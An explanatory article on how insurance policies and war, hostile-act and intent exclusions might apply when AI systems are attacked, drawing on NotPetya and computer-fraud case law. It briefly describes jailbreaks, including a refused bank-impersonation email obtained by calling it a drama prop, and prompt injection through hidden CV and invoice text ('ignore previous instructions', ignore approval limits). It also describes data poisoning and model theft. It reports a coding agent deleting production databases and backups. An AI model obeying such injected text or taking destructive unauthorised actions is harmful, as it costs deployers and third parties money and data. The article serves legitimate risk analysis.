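# Who pays when an AI system is attacked: war, hostile-act and misuse exclusions in insurance

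## Attacks on AI systems and the insurance that might pay

Insurance is a contract in which a company, the insurer, takes a fee from a customer, the insured, and promises to pay for certain losses. Nearly every business policy also contains exclusions, which are clauses that remove particular kinds of loss from the cover. Two common exclusions are for harm that somebody caused on purpose and for war, which many insurers have recently widened to include some cyber-attacks by states.

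Companies now use AI systems to answer customers, read email, write code and move money. When someone attacks one of these systems and causes a loss, whoever bears the loss turns to an insurer, which checks whether an exclusion applies. No court appears to have published a decision on how such exclusions apply to an attacked AI system, so lawyers must reason from older disputes. Most of those involved hacked computers, and a few involved murdered tenants or overloaded cranes.

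### The parties and the attacks

The developer trains an AI model and supplies it to others. The deployer is the company that uses the system, such as a bank with a chatbot or a law firm with a document reader. One company can be both. An attack also involves an attacker, a victim and one or, more often, several insurers, since developer and deployer buy their policies separately. The victim may be the deployer itself, if the attack shuts down its business, or an outsider who then sues. Insurers call the insured's own loss first-party loss and its liability to others third-party loss.

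In principle, the attacker owes all the damages. But *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) points out that those who misuse AI systems often have too little money to pay, or are criminals, terrorist groups or foreign governments beyond the reach of a court order. The dispute over who pays is therefore usually between parties who did not want the attack to happen.

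Most attacks on AI systems fall into four kinds. One is the jailbreak, in which a user's input gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, classes it as an attack by the system's own primary user. For example, a subscriber asks a writing assistant for an email that impersonates a bank, and the assistant refuses. He asks again, saying the email is a prop for a crime drama, and gets it. He has a paid account and a valid password, and he has not broken into any system. The person who loses her savings to the email has never dealt with the developer.

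With prompt injection the attacker need not be a customer. He hides instructions in material that the system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. One applicant puts hidden text in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. (NIST also uses the term for a user who overrides the system's instructions directly, and calls the hidden-text version "indirect" prompt injection. The narrower sense is the useful one here, because it separates the outsider from the account holder.)

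The weakness arises because a language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, with nothing inside it marking one part as a command and the other as data. Engineers largely solved a similar problem in databases by keeping commands and data separate. David C thinks they may never manage this as completely with language models, and advises companies to assume that some attacks will get through. The possible damage depends on what the system can do. A model that only scores CVs can approve the wrong candidate, while one with access to the payroll can do much more harm.

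Data poisoning starts earlier and works more slowly. The attacker plants corrupted material in a model's training data, or in a reference store that the system consults, so that the system later misbehaves. NIST gives the example of attackers who, around 2016, sent millions of emails to try to train Gmail's spam filter to let later malicious messages through. Modern models learn from text scraped from across the web, so an attacker has many places to plant material. Weil and colleagues cite 0.001 per cent of a dataset as enough to cause a targeted failure. The attacker may have left long before anyone notices the damage.

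The last kind of attack is theft of the model or of the credentials that give access to it. A thief can copy the model's files, or build an imitation from the model's answers to a large number of questions, which NIST calls model extraction. According to press reports cited by Weil and colleagues, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of how the company designed its technology, but not the models themselves. Credential theft is more common. For example, an employee types her password into a fake login page, and the thief captures the digital token that keeps her logged in. Attackers did this to the medical technology company Stryker, then used the company's own administration tools to wipe its devices in bulk. The Stryker attack was not an AI incident, but a thief with the token for an AI system could direct that system in the same way.

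### The policies

A company that suffers one of these attacks may hold several policies, each for a different sort of trouble:

- Cyber: the costs of a security breach, such as ransom payments, lost trading, system recovery, investigators and lawyers.
- Technology errors and omissions: claims by customers that the insured's technology or technical service failed and cost them money.
- General liability: claims by outsiders for accidental injury or property damage connected with the insured's business.
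- Crime: money or valuables that a thief, fraudster or dishonest employee takes from the insured.
- Property: damage to the insured's own buildings, equipment and stock, and under some wordings its data.

Each policy has a limit (the most the insurer will pay) and usually a retention (the first part of the loss, which the insured bears). It also has a trigger, the event that must happen before the insurer owes anything. Under the standard general liability form, the trigger is an "occurrence", defined as "an accident", as PropertyCasualty360's *Duty to Defend in Murder Case Covered by Commercial General Liability Form?* (2008) explains. Most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as unauthorised access to a computer. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), this suits some AI losses poorly, because an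 AI agent can do harm while using access its owner deliberately gave it.

Most of these forms predate the problem. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that people can describe the same AI loss as a cyber incident, a technology error, a professional failure or a crime, and each description leads to a different policy. Insurers use the term "silent cover" where the wording neither includes nor excludes AI losses, which leaves it unclear whether the policy pays. Affirmative cover explicitly includes the AI losses it pays for. A small market now sells it, while other insurers have written exclusions for AI.

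### Reading a policy

When an insurer refuses to pay, the insured must first show that the policy covers the loss. The insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), in which the New Jersey Appellate Division ruled that an old exclusion for hostile acts did not apply to a computer virus, sets out these rules clearly. It also explains that judges read promises of cover broadly and exclusions narrowly, and that if a clause has two plausible meanings, they adopt the one that favors the insured.

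The reasoning is that the insurer drafted the clause and could have made it clearer. New Jersey's rules are typical of American insurance law, though not universal, and Lockton's *Cyber insurance war exclusions, explained*, a broker's guide for buyers, describes much the same position for war exclusions in cyber policies.

Courts read exclusions narrowly, but they will not invent an ambiguity to help the insured or, in a phrase the New Jersey judges quoted, write "a better policy of insurance than the one purchased". The judges listed several exclusions that courts had enforced as written. One excluded accidents in which a crane lifted more than its registered capacity, and the insurer won because the insured admitted that the crane was overloaded. Another excluded claims over the improper handling of dead bodies, so the insurer did not have to pay when a cemetery and crematorium business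 faced claims that people had illegally removed and sold body parts from corpses in its care.

For attacks on AI systems, the burden of proof could matter as much as the policy wording, because evidence is likely to be thin. The hostile instruction may have been in one email among thousands, or the poisoned record in a dataset too large for anyone to read. If a deployer's cyber policy requires unauthorised access and nobody can establish how the attacker got the system to misbehave, the deployer may be unable to show that the policy covers the loss, and the insurer does not need to rely on an exclusion. An insurer that does rely on an exclusion for attacks by states has to prove a state's involvement, so the exclusion fails if investigators cannot say who was behind the attack, even if they know exactly how it worked.

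The insured's share of the burden of proof also varies with the policy. It is light under an "all risks" property policy, because such a policy covers any physical loss it does not exclude, unless the loss results from the insured's fraud or other intentional misconduct.

### Why insurers exclude war and deliberate harm

A simple example helps explain why insurers exclude war. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a one-in-100 chance every year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten a year, or $10 million, and will see more than twenty in fewer than one year in 500. It can charge each customer a little over $10,000 and stay in business. If instead a single event with the same one-in-100 chance hits all 1,000 customers together, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes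 $1 billion that it does not have in the other. Insurers use the term "accumulation" when many insured parties suffer losses from one cause at the same time.

War is the classic example of a risk that is hard to insure. In slides for the European Law Institute (2022), the insurance law scholars Stempel and Knutsen group it with floods and earthquakes as a "mega-risk". Such a risk causes mass damage in a short time, so policyholders all claim at once, just when the insurer's investments are losing value and its staff cannot examine claims carefully. Nobody knows how likely a war loss is, either. According to an earlier ruling on Agent Orange (the herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam), which the New Jersey judges quoted, the purpose of a war exclusion is to remove liability where it is "impossible to evaluate the risks". Insurers base ordinary premiums on records of civilian accidents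 and deaths, which are little help in pricing war risks.

Deliberate harm by the insured is a different problem, whatever the size of the loss. Insurance is for accidents. An owner who burns down his own shed for $5,000 doesn't threaten an insurer's solvency, but paying him would encourage people to light fires. An insurer also can't set a sensible premium for an event that the buyer can cause at will.

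Leung and colleagues use six conditions for an insurable risk that distinguish war from arson by the insured. Losses should be independent of one another and bounded in size, with a probability that someone can estimate, and war losses meet none of these requirements. Losses should also happen by chance, not through intentional acts by the insured, which rules out arson by a policyholder. A factory owner whose building is shelled has done nothing wrong, but the insurer refuses the claim because of who fired and how many others they hit.

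The clauses written for these reasons do not always suit attacks on AI systems. Thousands of companies may build on one developer's model, and a criminal who hijacked it could cause the kind of linked losses that make war uninsurable, even with no state involved. Leung and colleagues regard dependence on a few model suppliers as the one truly new insurance problem that AI has created. By contrast, a government's hackers might steal one company's model and harm nobody else. An insurer could price that risk like any burglary, but a broadly worded state-attack exclusion might still apply.

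### Whose intention counts

In *Agoado Corp. v. Intl. Ins* (2000), the New York Court of Appeals treated a deliberate attack by an outsider as an accident for insurance purposes. An unknown attacker had killed a tenant, and the family sued the landlord for poor security. The landlord's insurer argued that a murder is not an accident, but the court held that the liability policy covered the attack, as Landlord v. Tenant's *Landlord Covered for Assault on Tenant by Unknown Assailant* reported. The same court stated the usual approach in *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v Langan* (2011), which is to ask whether the event was "unexpected, unusual and unforeseen" from the insured's point of view.

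A deployer whose chatbot has been turned against its customers looks a lot like that landlord, but the analogy settles only what "accident" means. An insurer can still exclude criminal acts by anyone. The landlord's innocence would not help him against a clearly worded exclusion of that kind, or if the killer had been a soldier in an invading army.

An attack on an AI system is nearly always deliberate, but the company claiming on its insurance almost never intended it. When a policy excludes intentional, criminal or hostile acts, does the exclusion depend on the intent of the attacker or of the developer or deployer who bought the policy? Does the answer change if the attacker works for a government, and how would anyone prove that? If the exclusion applies, does the developer, the deployer or the victim bear the loss?

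## Matching the attack to a policy

Before considering any exclusion, a claims handler compares the facts of the attack with the trigger of each policy the attacked company holds. If no trigger matches, the company bears the loss, whether the attacker was a criminal or a soldier.

The facts to record are:

- What the attacker targeted: the model, its training data, a reference store, a user's account, or an agent with access to other systems.
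- The route: a stolen password, a conversation, hidden text or a planted document.
- Whose system it was: the deployer's own, or the developer's.
- Who lost what: money, data, trading income or, for an outsider, perhaps health or property.
- The dates: when the attack began, when somebody noticed, and when any victim made a claim.

The same kind of attack can fall under different policies, depending on the loss it causes. Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to read suppliers' emails, and one email contains hidden instructions. If the agent sends $300,000 to a fraudster, the loss probably falls under the crime policy. If it forwards the customer list, the wholesaler has a data breach and turns to its cyber policy. If the wholesaler also runs the agent as a service for other firms, and the agent places a ruinous order for one of them, that firm's claim falls under the wholesaler's technology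 errors and omissions policy.

Insurers are reluctant to match attacks to policies in public. In September 2026 the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four AI losses: a payment fraud using a deepfake (a synthetic imitation of a real person), a data breach, a defective output that harms an outsider, and an outage at an AI provider. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out that the two firms wrote that each loss would engage different policies but did not name them.

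### Did anyone get in without permission?

An attack using stolen credentials fits the usual cyber trigger, which is unauthorised access or some other failure of security. A thief who uses an employee's login token to direct a company's AI agent has got in without permission, even though the token is valid. Breaking in and copying a model's files also fits, but the policy may pay only for the investigators and lawyers, since cyber policies commonly exclude the lost value of a trade secret.

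The jailbreak fits badly because the subscriber who obtained the fake bank email broke the terms of use but did not obviously gain access without permission. New York's highest court made a similar distinction in *Universal American Corp. v. National Union* (2015). A health insurer had lost more than $18 million to fraudulent bills for treatment that patients never received. Its own policy covered the "fraudulent entry" of data into its computer system, which the judges held meant unauthorised access, not false content submitted by authorised users. That was not a cyber policy, but an insurer refusing a jailbreak claim would surely cite the case.

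The insured can reply that some cyber policies also cover an authorised person's unauthorised use of a system. Claims Journal gives an employee who steals company data as an example of an ordinary security event. The insured can also point to the result of the jailbreak. If a user gets a clinic's chatbot to reveal another patient's records, the clinic has a data breach, which its policy may cover however it happened.

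The woman who lost her savings to the fake bank email is harder to help. If she sues the developer, its cyber policy probably won't cover the claim, because its systems worked normally and leaked nothing. The general liability policy is a poor fit too, because she lost money, which is neither an injury nor damage to property. The errors and omissions policy is the most likely to cover her claim, but some versions cover only claims by customers, and she wasn't a customer.

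Prompt injection is the arguable case, because there is an attacker but often no break-in. The wholesaler gave its agent access to the mailbox and the payment system. The attacker only sent an email, which anyone may do, and the agent acted on it using its own access. An insurer can argue that nobody gained access the wholesaler had not granted. The wholesaler can answer that it granted access to an agent working for the company, and that a stranger who takes over the agent is using the company's system without permission. Similarly, a man who uses a forged letter to persuade a hotel receptionist to open a guest's safe has no authority to see inside, even though the receptionist had authority to open it.

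Leung and colleagues use the question of whether prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System" as an example of a gray area. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) lists prompt injection among the causes of loss that can occur without a network breach. If a court finds both readings plausible, the rule that ambiguity counts against the insurer should help the insured. Clear wording would remove that advantage, and insurers are now rewriting these clauses.

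Insurers and brokers discussed the problem with Reuters in August 2026, in an article carried by Claims Journal. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of Armilla AI, which sells AI cover, expected cyber policies to pay for some losses caused by agents. He thought the harder cases were those with "no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorized credential use". Serene Davis of the insurer QBE said that if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the losses stay within the cyber policy. Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh said underwriters recognised that their product had to keep responding to such events.

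These statements are reassuring about some prompt injections but not others. By Davis's test, a policy should cover the loss when an email gets the agent to hand over customer data, because a data breach is a conventional cyber incident, but it might not when the email gets the agent to approve a false refund. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms, raised a related concern that some insurers may classify a costly decision by an agent acting as designed as a non-cyber event. An insurer could try to extend that to a hijacked agent, arguing that it was designed to follow instructions. That argument seems weak to the extent that people buy cyber insurance to cover deliberate attacks by outsiders.

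The insured is in a worse position when nobody attacked. In April 2026 a coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted the production databases and backups in nine seconds, using a valid access token with too many permissions. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, argues that cyber wording assumes an intruder, so an incident like this may not trigger coverage. He adds that the more an AI system can do without a person, the less likely a policy is to respond. A hijacked agent looks just like the one at PocketOS if the logs no longer show the hidden instruction.

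Leung and colleagues still expect most prompt injection claims to remain cyber claims in the near term. Attackers who hijack an AI system often then steal credentials or data, and cyber policies already cover such theft. They also note that cyber insurers have tended to cover new methods of attack, as they did with ransomware. On this view, separate AI policies would supplement cyber policies by paying for the model's own errors.

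Data poisoning involves unauthorised access if the attacker breaks into the deployer's reference store and changes the records. If the attacker instead posts false material on a public website and the developer's software collects it for training, there is no unauthorised access, and the attacker never touches the deployer's own systems. The deployer would then have to describe its loss as a failure of the technology.

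### When did the poisoning begin?

The long delay before anyone notices poisoning also makes it harder to tell which year's policy applies. Policies usually last a year and differ in which event must happen during that year for the insurer to pay.

Most technology errors and omissions policies, and the liability part of most cyber policies, are "claims-made". The policy that applies is the one in force when the victim makes the claim, regardless of when the mistake happened. Many of these policies also exclude events before a set "retroactive date".

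For example, suppose that in March 2024 an intruder alters dosage records in a reference store that a medical supplier's AI assistant consults. The supplier has a policy for 2026 with a retroactive date of January 2025. In October 2026 a hospital sues over bad advice from the assistant. The claim falls within the policy year, so coverage depends on which event must come after the retroactive date, and a few words in a definition may decide that. If that event is the security failure, the policy doesn't cover the claim, because the intrusion happened in 2024. If it is the supplier's own mistake, the supplier can point to the advice it gave in 2026.

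The part of a cyber policy that pays the insured's own costs usually covers incidents that the insured first discovers while the policy is in force. This suits poisoning better, unless a retroactive date also applies. But the insurer and the insured can disagree about the date of discovery. A company's engineers might notice strange answers in May and trace the cause in September, after the company has renewed its insurance in July. The July insurer could argue that the company discovered the problem in May and should have disclosed it when applying.

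A company that changes insurer or closes down can often buy an extended reporting period, which some policies call a discovery period. It lets the company report claims after the old policy ends, but normally only for events that happened before then. Without this extension, the old policy is of little use if it ends before anyone finds the poisoned records.

General liability policies usually work on an "occurrence" basis, meaning they respond to injury or damage during the policy year, even if the victim sues much later. Poisoning that took place before the policy began is therefore less of an obstacle to coverage. Some crime policies cover any loss the company discovers during the policy period, while others cover only losses that occur in that period and give the company a limited time afterwards, often a year, to discover them.

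A deployer that records who changed its reference store, and when, may be able to prove which policy applies. Without those records, it could be sure that somebody had poisoned its system and still fail to show that the attack fell within any policy's dates.

### When an agent pays the wrong person

If a fraudster tricks a company's AI agent into sending him money, the company will probably claim on its crime policy. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim, but courts have dealt with similar ones in which an employee paid a fraudster after reading a convincing email. Those disputes were usually over "computer fraud" cover, and whether the company's loss resulted directly from such fraud.

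In *Apache Corp. v. Great American Insurance* (2016), someone phoned an employee of Apache, an oil company, pretended to represent a supplier and asked to change the supplier's bank details. The employee asked for a written request. An email arrived with a letter on what looked like the supplier's letterhead, and an employee checked it by calling the number on the letter. Apache then paid about $7 million of genuine invoices into the fraudster's account. Its policy covered loss "resulting directly from the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer". The federal appeals court for Texas and neighboring states held that the email was merely incidental to a payment that Apache had authorised, so the policy did not cover the loss. The judges reasoned that a broader reading would turn computer-fraud cover into cover for almost any fraud, since nearly every fraud now involves an email.

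Two other federal appeals courts took a broader view in July 2018. In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers*, a Michigan manufacturer wired about $834,000 to someone posing as its Chinese supplier. The insurer argued that the company's own steps between the email and the payment made the loss indirect, and that computer fraud meant something like hacking. The court rejected both arguments, reasoning that the false emails had induced all of those steps and that the insurer could have limited the definition to hacking.

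In *Medidata Solutions v. Federal Insurance*, employees of a New York software company sent about $4.8 million to a fraudster whose emails appeared to come from the company's president. The policy covered fraudulent entry of data into a computer system and fraudulent changes to data in it. Medidata conceded that nobody had hacked it, but the court still found a fraudulent entry because the fraudster had put code into the email system that disguised the sender. The court distinguished *Universal American*, where the fraud was only in the content of the claims. It also held that the employees' decision to pay did not break the link between the emails and the loss.

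The *American Tooling* reading would extend most easily to fraud against an AI agent. A fraudster who emails an agent has used a computer to cause a transfer, and the agent's steps between reading the email and paying seem no more of an interruption than an employee's. *Apache* looks worse for the insured, but in that case people made calls and approved changes. Fraud against an agent may happen entirely through computers, which makes it harder to call the computer's role incidental. The insurer's better argument would be that the payment was authorised, because the company had given the agent the power to pay.

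Under *Medidata*-style wording, coverage might depend on the kind of trick. An invoice with hidden text instructing the agent to ignore its approval limit resembles the disguising code in that case, since the attacker has inserted something that changes how the system behaves. If the invoice only gives false bank details, the case is closer to *Universal American*, because the agent read the invoice correctly and accepted the details as true. The company's loss is the same either way. It isn't clear that courts would accept the distinction, especially since a language model receives false information and commands as the same kind of text, but a lawyer would have good reason to preserve the invoice as evidence.

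Old wording could also help the insured by accident. The policy in *American Tooling* excluded losses from data that "a natural person" with authority entered into the insured's system. The court held that the exclusion did not apply for other reasons, but in *Aqua Star v. Travelers* (2018) another appeals court enforced the same kind of clause against a seafood importer whose employees had entered a fraudster's bank details. On a literal reading, the clause would not apply if an AI agent had entered them, because an AI agent is not a natural person.

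Many insurers now sell separate "social engineering" cover for payments made through deception, but it often requires someone to deceive an employee. Recent additions to cyber policies address deepfakes used to fool people, but they do not necessarily cover attacks that fool an AI system. In one deepfake fraud, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million after a video call with imitation executives. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, expects insurers and policyholders to argue over whether a transfer like Arup's was voluntary or fraudulent.

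### How many insurers have taken a position

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market by pairing each of 55 threats to or from AI systems with each of 26 insurance items, making 1,430 pairs. The items were 14 products or endorsements that claim to cover AI, six older kinds of policy such as cyber and crime, and six sets of actual or expected AI exclusions. Three people independently coded each pair as affirmative, silent, excluded or no public position, using insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and the trade press. They settled disagreements by discussion and chose the more cautious code where doubt remained.

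About two-thirds of the pairs had no public position. Of the other 461, the coders marked 52.7 per cent affirmative, 27.5 per cent silent and 19.7 per cent excluded. Data poisoning was among the threats with the most claimed cover, with eight affirmative codes. Prompt injection through hidden text had five affirmative codes, three silent and two excluded.

These figures measure what insurers claim in public, not what their contracts would pay. If a product page named a threat, the coders marked that threat affirmative without seeing the policy, so the researchers call their affirmative share an upper bound. The share also depends on which products they listed. More than half of the 26 items were included because they advertise AI cover, whereas a typical company holds the older policies. A risk manager can therefore learn little from the 52.7 per cent about how likely her own company is to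 be covered.

Claimed cover does not follow the losses either. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study that compared the same threats with 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Model drift, the gradual decline in a system's performance as the world departs from its training data, had seven affirmative codes but no recorded incidents, while deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat, had three affirmative codes.

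A September 2026 report from the research institute RAND, by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, uses the forms that American insurers file with state regulators to sort insurers into three groups, according to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. One group excludes some AI losses, another expressly covers some, and the third and largest has not declared a position. RAND identified the insurers with exclusions from their filings but inferred the third group by elimination, so that group's size is less certain than its existence. An insurer can also belong to one group for its general liability policies and another for its cyber policies.

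Other figures are consistent with this, though they measure different things. In a July 2026 report, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover and so benefits from worry about gaps in cover, estimated that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may fall under conventional policies (reported by Rosanes). Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, says that more than 60 American insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all use them yet.

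*Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that several existing kinds of liability insurance already cover AI liability without mentioning it, and predicts that worries about insuring it will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. This is convincing for policies with broad coverage. A general liability policy covers accidental injury whether the cause is a ladder or a robot, so the insured benefits if the policy doesn't mention AI.

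The argument that a policy covers an AI attack because it doesn't mention AI is much less convincing when the policy pays only after a listed event, such as unauthorised access. The insured still has to prove the event. According to Hinton, RAND concludes that silence about AI leaves cover possible and makes a dispute more likely.

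## Testing the older war and hostile-act wording

When a government is suspected of attacking an AI system, the insurer will check the policy for a war exclusion. The best guide to how a court would read that exclusion is the litigation over NotPetya, a computer virus that struck companies around the world in June 2017. One victim was Merck, an American drug company whose property policies excluded loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, military forces or an agent of either.

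Insurers have used war exclusions for centuries, and variants of Merck's phrase since the 1950s. Many policies still contain similar wording. *Insurance in Times of War* (Masters, 2022) reproduces a standard American clause for liability policies that excludes "warlike action by a military force". Insurers outside Lloyd's of London, which now requires newer clauses, often still use a cyber war exclusion close to a form from before the Second World War, according to *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

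After NotPetya, insurers also began adding separate cyber exclusions to property and liability policies, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). Such an exclusion may defeat a claim for an attacked AI system even if the war exclusion doesn't apply.

### How NotPetya reached Merck

Like other companies doing business in Ukraine, Merck used a program called M.E.Doc to send invoices and tax data to the Ukrainian government. According to the 2023 opinion of the New Jersey Appellate Division, attackers got into the software maker's systems before 14 April 2017 and built back doors into its updates. A Merck server in Ukraine automatically checked for updates and downloaded the malicious versions. On 27 June NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within ninety seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and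 eventually more than 40,000.

NotPetya encrypted files and displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had not designed it to let victims recover their data, according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*. It spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the country's largest oil producer. It also disrupted Merck's manufacturing, research and sales, and the company claimed more than $1.4 billion.

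Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. They defined physical damage to include the corruption of data or software, so Merck could bring its loss within the cover and leave the insurers to prove an exclusion. (That definition could help with an AI claim too. A company whose reference store an attacker had poisoned could argue that its data was corrupt.)

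Most of the insurers refused to pay. Their consultants concluded that people working for Russia had very likely organised the attack. Merck disputed this, but the courts never had to decide the point. Many insurers settled during the case, and the eight that remained at the appeal were disputing $699,475,000.

### The military-action test

In December 2021 the trial court ruled for Merck on the exclusion without holding a trial. The judge reasoned that insurers knew cyber-attacks were becoming common but had kept the old wording, so Merck had "every right to anticipate" that the exclusion applied only to traditional warfare.

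On appeal, the insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit and relied on "hostile". They argued that it meant adverse, unfriendly or showing a desire to harm, so the exclusion applied whenever a government acted out of ill will. The appeal judges disagreed, holding that the clause "requires the involvement of military action" and that a court should give the words of an exclusion their narrowest meaning, not the broadest one in the dictionary. They saw NotPetya as an attack on a non-military company that supplied accounting software to non-military customers. The London insurance lawyers at DAC Beachcroft note in *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023) that proof that Russia was responsible would not have been enough for the exclusion to apply.

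The judges worded the test slightly differently in different parts of the opinion. At the end, they said that such clauses concern acts connected to war "or, at least, to a military action or objective". A hacker can have a military objective without taking part in what most people would call military action, so the choice between the two versions could decide a claim over an AI system that an army uses.

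The judges found support in older cases, including two that insurers had won. In *International Dairy* (1970), an unidentified aircraft dropped a parachute flare near Saigon during the Vietnam War. The flare drifted onto a milk-processing plant and started a fire. The court applied the exclusion because the aircraft had obviously dropped the flare in connection with military operations. In *Diamond Shamrock* (1992), a manufacturer of Agent Orange had paid towards a settlement with veterans exposed to the herbicide in Vietnam, and claimed on its liability insurance. The court applied a war exclusion here too. Both sides agreed that the herbicide's only foreseeable use was to wage war in Vietnam.

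The insurers lost where the attackers were not a government. In *Pan American World Airways, Inc. v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co* (1974), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that war in an insurance policy means hostilities between governments or bodies that function as governments. Armed men had hijacked a flight from Brussels to New York, let the passengers and crew off, and blown up the aircraft.

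The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, followed this approach in *Universal Cable Productions, LLC v. Atlantic Specialty Insurance Company* (2019). Universal had moved the filming of a television series out of Jerusalem in 2014 because Hamas was firing rockets into Israel, and its insurer refused the claim. The court held that the exclusions for "war" and "warlike action by a military force" both required the involvement of a government, in law or in practice, and that Hamas was not one. It sent the case back to the trial court to consider a separate exclusion for insurrection and revolution.

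In *Universal Cable*, the court refused to apply the usual rule that ambiguous terms are read in the insured's favor, because Universal was a sophisticated buyer whose own broker had proposed the standard wording. A large bank or AI developer that negotiates its policy through a broker might also lose the benefit of that rule.

### Was Merck collateral damage?

The insurers' better argument, compared with the one about ill will, was that NotPetya was part of an armed conflict. At the appeal hearing, a lawyer for the insurer AIG said that Russia had launched it to cripple Ukraine's government and main businesses during a conflict between the two countries, and that Merck's losses were "collateral damage" (Liberatore 2023, *NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel*). The American government had similarly said in 2018 that "the Russian military launched" the attack, and had linked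 it to the "ongoing conflict", according to SecurityWeek. On this account, the appeal judges were wrong to describe NotPetya as wholly outside any armed conflict.

*International Dairy* helps this argument considerably, because the exclusion applied even though the milk plant took no part in the war, nobody aimed the flare at it, and a flare is not designed to destroy anything. *Diamond Shamrock* helps a little, because the exclusion there did not mention herbicides, just as Merck's did not mention computers. A lawyer for the insurers' trade association argued that insurers cannot be expected to list every method of attack in a general exclusion, and that requiring them to do so would cast doubt on other exclusions whenever something new happened.

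The judges answered that the veterans in *Diamond Shamrock* were military personnel harmed by a chemical whose sole purpose was war, whereas NotPetya was not sufficiently linked to a military action or objective. They compared NotPetya with a 1922 case in which two cargo ships in a wartime convoy collided because of bad navigation. The collision was not a war loss, even though the ships were in a convoy because of the war.

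That comparison is weak because bad navigation was a separate and innocent cause, whereas the insurers said that NotPetya was itself the hostile act. Merck's stronger point is that the attack looked nothing like a military operation. It disrupted accounting software and business networks, involved no troops or weapons, and there was no evidence that it injured anyone. The presiding judge, Heidi Currier, also asked how the attack could be warlike when so much of the damage was in the United States, where Merck had suffered more than 80 per cent of its losses. The location of the damage seems less important than she implied, because a flare dropped in a military operation is still part of that operation if it drifts across a border.

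Insurers can also argue that if the clause applies only to military action, "hostile" seems to add little to "warlike", and "in time of peace" seems odd. The phrase "in time of peace" is easy to explain, because a government can bomb a port without being at war. The word "hostile" is harder, and the judges did not explain what kind of military action would be hostile but not warlike. But the insurers' definition was far too broad, since it would cover a tax inspector who smashed a company's server in anger.

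The ruling therefore seems right on the wording of Merck's policies, given that courts read exclusions narrowly. Its weakest part is the claim that NotPetya had nothing to do with an armed conflict. A court with better evidence of a military purpose, or one that read exclusions less narrowly, could reasonably decide a similar case for the insurers.

### What the courts left open

The New Jersey judges declined the insurers' request to say which cyber-attacks the exclusion would cover. The law firm Simpson Thacher, in *New Jersey Appellate Court Affirms That War Exclusion Does Not Bar Coverage* (2023), therefore reads the decision as leaving open whether the exclusion could apply to an attack with different facts. The state's highest court agreed to hear a further appeal, and outsiders filed opposing briefs on international law. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *International Law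 and Insurance Litigation*, one side argued that malicious cyber activity like NotPetya was not war, while the other stressed that the laws of war apply to cyber operations during armed conflict. The parties settled on confidential terms in January 2024, just before the hearing. The 2023 ruling still stands, but it binds only lower courts in New Jersey, and judges elsewhere can choose whether to follow it.

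The other large NotPetya dispute ended without a ruling. Mondelez, the maker of Oreo biscuits, lost about 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops and claimed more than $100 million from its insurer, Zurich. Its property policy expressly covered damage to data and software, including damage from "the malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction". That wording could help a company whose AI agent deleted files after reading a hidden command. But the policy also had an exclusion almost identical to the one in Merck's policy.

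Masters reports that Zurich first agreed to advance Mondelez $10 million, then denied the claim on 1 June 2018 under the war exclusion, withdrew the denial in July, and reinstated it in October. Mondelez sued the next day. In March 2018, Zurich had described NotPetya as ransomware and cited it as a reason to buy cyber insurance. The case went to a jury trial in Illinois in October 2022. *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close* (Wood, 2022) reports that the parties settled on the day the trial was due to close. They did not disclose the terms. A broker at Aon told The Record that Mondelez had been in the stronger position, but a settlement is weak evidence of how a jury would have read the clause.

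Simmons & Simmons think that an English court "might well reach a different conclusion" from the one in *Merck*. The New Jersey trial judge relied on what Merck could expect. IUMI, the international association of marine insurers, explains that English law instead disregards the parties' own expectations and asks what a reasonable person would have understood the words to mean. Simmons & Simmons add that the London market has since reviewed its wordings to deal with cyber risk. That review could help insurers, because it makes it harder for an insured to say that nobody had cyber-attacks in mind. It could also help insureds, because an insurer that kept the old words had a clear chance to change them.

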